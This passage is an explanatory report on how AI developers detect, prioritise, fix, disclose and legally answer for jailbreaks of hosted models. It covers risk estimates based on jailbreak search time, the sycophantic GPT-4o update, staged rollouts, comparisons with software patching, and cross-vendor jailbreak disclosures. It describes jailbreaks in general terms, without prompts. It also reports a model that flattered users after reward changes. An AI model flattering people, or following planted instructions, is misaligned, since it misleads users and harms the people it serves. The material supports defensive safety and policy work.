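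Suspending one capability is more drastic, though much less so than withdrawing the model. If the developer enforces the suspension with a classifier that has to recognise the subject of each request, a jailbreak that disguises the subject may get past the classifier too. Switching off a tool is more reliable, because an agent whose email tool is off can't send email even if it tries to follow a planted instruction to do so.

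### Turning search time into an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They reason that a novice will spend only a limited amount of time on the project, so time spent getting past safeguards leaves less for the rest of the work.

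To find out how much time the safeguards cost, the developer pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer also asks experts to estimate how many people try each year (a), how much damage one success would do (D), how long people persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. If the chance of success after time t is p(t), and f(t) is the distribution of how long people persist, the expected damage per year is:

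R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with it. The difference, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is the damage that the assistant adds. Safeguards change p(t) by slowing people down. If a novice could send Q requests a week to an unguarded model, r requests would take r/Q weeks. Getting past the safeguards for those requests takes an extra E(r) weeks. The novice therefore makes the same progress, but later:

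p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

An invented example shows how repair time affects the result. Each year, 100 novices work for 100 days each and then give up. Each success causes $100 million in damage. Without the model, 1% of novices succeed. With an unguarded model, the chance of success rises by 0.06 percentage points a day and reaches 6% on day 100. With safeguards, each novice has to spend five days finding a universal jailbreak, which works until the developer fixes it and the novice has to search again.

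| Time until the developer fixes each jailbreak | Days of useful access | Chance of success | Damage added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 95 | 5.7% | $470 million |
| 20 days | 80 | 4.8% | $380 million |
| 5 days | 50 | 3.0% | $200 million |
| 1 day | 16 | 0.96% | None |

With one-day repairs, novices lose so much time to searching that they would do slightly better without the model. If the developer has set a limit of $250 million on added damage, five-day repairs are fast enough. But if the red team keeps working after launch and learns to find a jailbreak in two and a half days, and novices can do the same, they get 65 days of access and the added damage rises to $290 million. The developer would then need to get back under the limit, and cutting the repair time to three days would lower the damage to $224 million.

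Clymer and colleagues want developers to use the risk estimate as a continuous signal. Under their proposal, a developer doesn't release a model whose estimated risk is above the limit. After release, it keeps testing, and if the risk is forecast to exceed the limit, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month. They chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk took three months to cross the limit, because people need time to turn answers into harm, so a month was soon enough in that case.

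The example case optimistically assumes that the developer adds new jailbreaks to the training data of both its classifiers and its main model, and updates them all every 24 hours. Anthropic gives a range of 1 to 10 days for a classifier alone.

The inputs are also very uncertain, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. If the invented example had 200 novices a year, all the damage figures would double, although the safeguards would be no worse. The model is therefore more useful for comparing two repair times than for deciding whether a product is safe. It also doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests, a problem the researchers leave open. Cyberattacks are difficult too, because there are so many ways to cause harm that a red team can't easily test a representative set.

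### When testing misses a fault

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was not an emergency repair, went through the company's normal tests and was still released with a serious fault. A developer that cuts testing short to fix a jailbreak should expect to miss more faults.

OpenAI believes that its changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from flattering people. None of the tests before launch specifically measured flattery. In a trial, a small number of users compared the new model with the old one and seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the trial and launched the update.

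The trial had much the same weakness as the training. People often like being flattered, so asking them what they like is a poor way to detect flattery. A jailbreak fix can fail in a similar way. If a developer tests a new classifier only on attacks and a general sample of harmless requests, it may not notice that the classifier now blocks nurses who ask about overdoses. The developer needs to collect separate sets of harmless requests for such groups in advance, because nobody will have time to do so during an emergency.

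OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. It also planned to let volunteers test some updates and give feedback before the general release.

A developer can catch some faults by testing on live traffic, as Cisco does in shadow mode. This works well for classifiers but is less useful for a new main model, because users don't see its answers and the developer can't learn how they would react.

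Another safeguard is to release an update to a small share of users and expand it in stages. OpenAI gave the GPT-4o update to everyone by the Friday, then monitored it over the weekend. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the company had stopped at 1% until the Monday, roughly 5 million people would have had the new version. But the earlier trial had not alarmed anyone, so a slower rollout would have helped only if staff had also looked for the right problem.

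Rolling out a jailbreak fix gradually leaves some accounts unprotected until the rollout finishes. If a random half of all accounts have the fix, an attacker with five accounts has a 97% chance of holding at least one without it. It therefore makes sense to apply a narrow temporary block to every account at once and keep it in place while the retrained classifier rolls out gradually.

Developers also need to be able to undo an update. OpenAI's rollback took about a day because the company wanted to avoid new problems. Undoing a jailbreak fix makes the jailbreak work again, so developers should keep the temporary block in place until they know its replacement works. If attackers corrupted the training data, developers must remove the bad samples before trying again.

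### Comparison with software flaws

Software companies face a similar race, and attackers have become faster. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google found that the first attack on a flaw came, on average, 63 days after the patch was released in 2018 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025.

Other estimates differ because they measure from different starting points or count different flaws. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, reports the security company CrowdStrike's finding that, among flaws with published working attack code, attackers exploited 91% within 48 hours and one within 35 minutes. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws that became known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to known exploitation was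 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

Garrity's data also suggest that AI has not yet caused a surge in rapid attacks. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in the comparison periods in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had risen sharply. Attackers were known to have exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI assistance.

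Users are often slow to install patches. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that flaws attackers were known to be using took a median of 87 days to patch. The figure comes from data collected in February 2026 and may have changed since. Developers of hosted AI models have a big advantage because their customers don't have to install updates. When OpenAI or Anthropic changes a classifier, the change protects every customer.

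A software patch usually lasts longer than a jailbreak fix. A programmer who finds the faulty line of code can correct it and be fairly confident that the attack no longer works. A jailbreak often has no such line, so a reworded version may still work after the fix. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Swanda and colleagues compare their work to malware protection, which also relies on frequent updates and can't promise immunity.

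Software practice is still a useful model for deciding what to repair first. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) ordered federal agencies to repair flaws according to risk. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes deadlines of 3 to 60 days, though the least urgent flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. The deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and how much control the flaw gives them. Tenable counts 16 combinations of these factors, and the most dangerous have the three-day deadline.

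AI developers could set deadlines for fixing jailbreaks similarly. A public jailbreak that works automatically and is already in use should come first, even if a private one could unlock something worse. Resilient Cyber argues that a flaw's technical severity is a poor guide to repair order without this kind of context. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Each deadline would also have to specify what counts as a repair. Blocking the reported prompt within a day is easy, so a second deadline should cover variants absent from the classifier's training data.

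For the most dangerous flaws, CISA also requires agencies to check whether anyone broke in before the patch. An AI developer can similarly search past conversations for earlier uses of a jailbreak, which might reveal someone partway through a weapons project. This is possible only if the developer has kept the conversations. Anthropic began keeping them for 30 days with Fable 5.

### Disclosing jailbreaks

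People who find a software flaw commonly tell the maker privately and wait for a patch before publishing. A jailbreak may affect many makers at once. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked with almost the same wording on services from at least seven companies. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and DeepSeek on March 6, 2025. It notified Meta on March 18 and X, for the Grok chatbot, on April 8, then published the notice on April 25. The first five companies had 50 days to prepare, while X had 17.

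The notice says that vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it includes a statement only from DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its architecture, and promised to keep improving its protection. CERT/CC lists the status of the other six vendors as unknown. Customers could not learn from the notice which services were safe or when they had become safe. A notice about a software flaw can usually identify a corrected version, but a hosted model may change without a visible new version.

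A longer delay doesn't necessarily produce a more informative report. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Educational Research Document" Tactic* describes a jailbreak that the programme disclosed on July 15, 2025 and published 377 days later, on July 27, 2026. It lists eight models from five companies and rates the severity as low. 0DIN reserves the full prompts for paying customers, which keeps them from casual attackers, but there is no information on the public page about whether any of the companies fixed the problem. One of the models, DeepSeek R1, can be downloaded, so a fix would not have reached every copy however long 0DIN waited.

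Even a brief description of a flaw may now reveal enough for attackers to find it. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a software flaw from only a rough idea of what it was. The programmer could have exploited it well before the public patch. A similar hint might help an automated search for jailbreaks, though this example concerns software.

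A sensible rule would be to send the full jailbreak prompt privately to every affected developer and a government tester on the same day. Once the developers have blocked it, they could publish the dates of discovery, report and repair, along with the severity and the models affected. Attackers would learn little from those dates, and outsiders could finally calculate exposure windows. The rule would still need a publication deadline, because otherwise one slow company could keep everyone else's customers uninformed indefinitely.

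### Legal duties

Neither EU law nor US federal law sets a specific deadline for fixing a jailbreak. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. A developer that left a dangerous jailbreak open for months could have trouble showing that it had met the first duty.

Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report within 24 hours any software flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 2027, they must also fix flaws without delay. These duties could apply to a faulty AI browser, but it is unclear how far they cover a jailbreak of a hosted model.

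California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A jailbreak that has caused no harm would not normally qualify, and the law sets no deadline for fixing jailbreaks.

CISA's deadlines of 3 to 60 days bind federal agencies, not AI developers, but they can still affect companies that sell to the government. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by December 7, 2026. These rules concern software flaws, and jailbreaks don't usually receive the standard identification numbers that CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws relies on. CISA has also told agencies to review their contracts. An agency that buys an AI service could use that review to add a deadline for fixing jailbreaks, although the directive doesn't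 require one.
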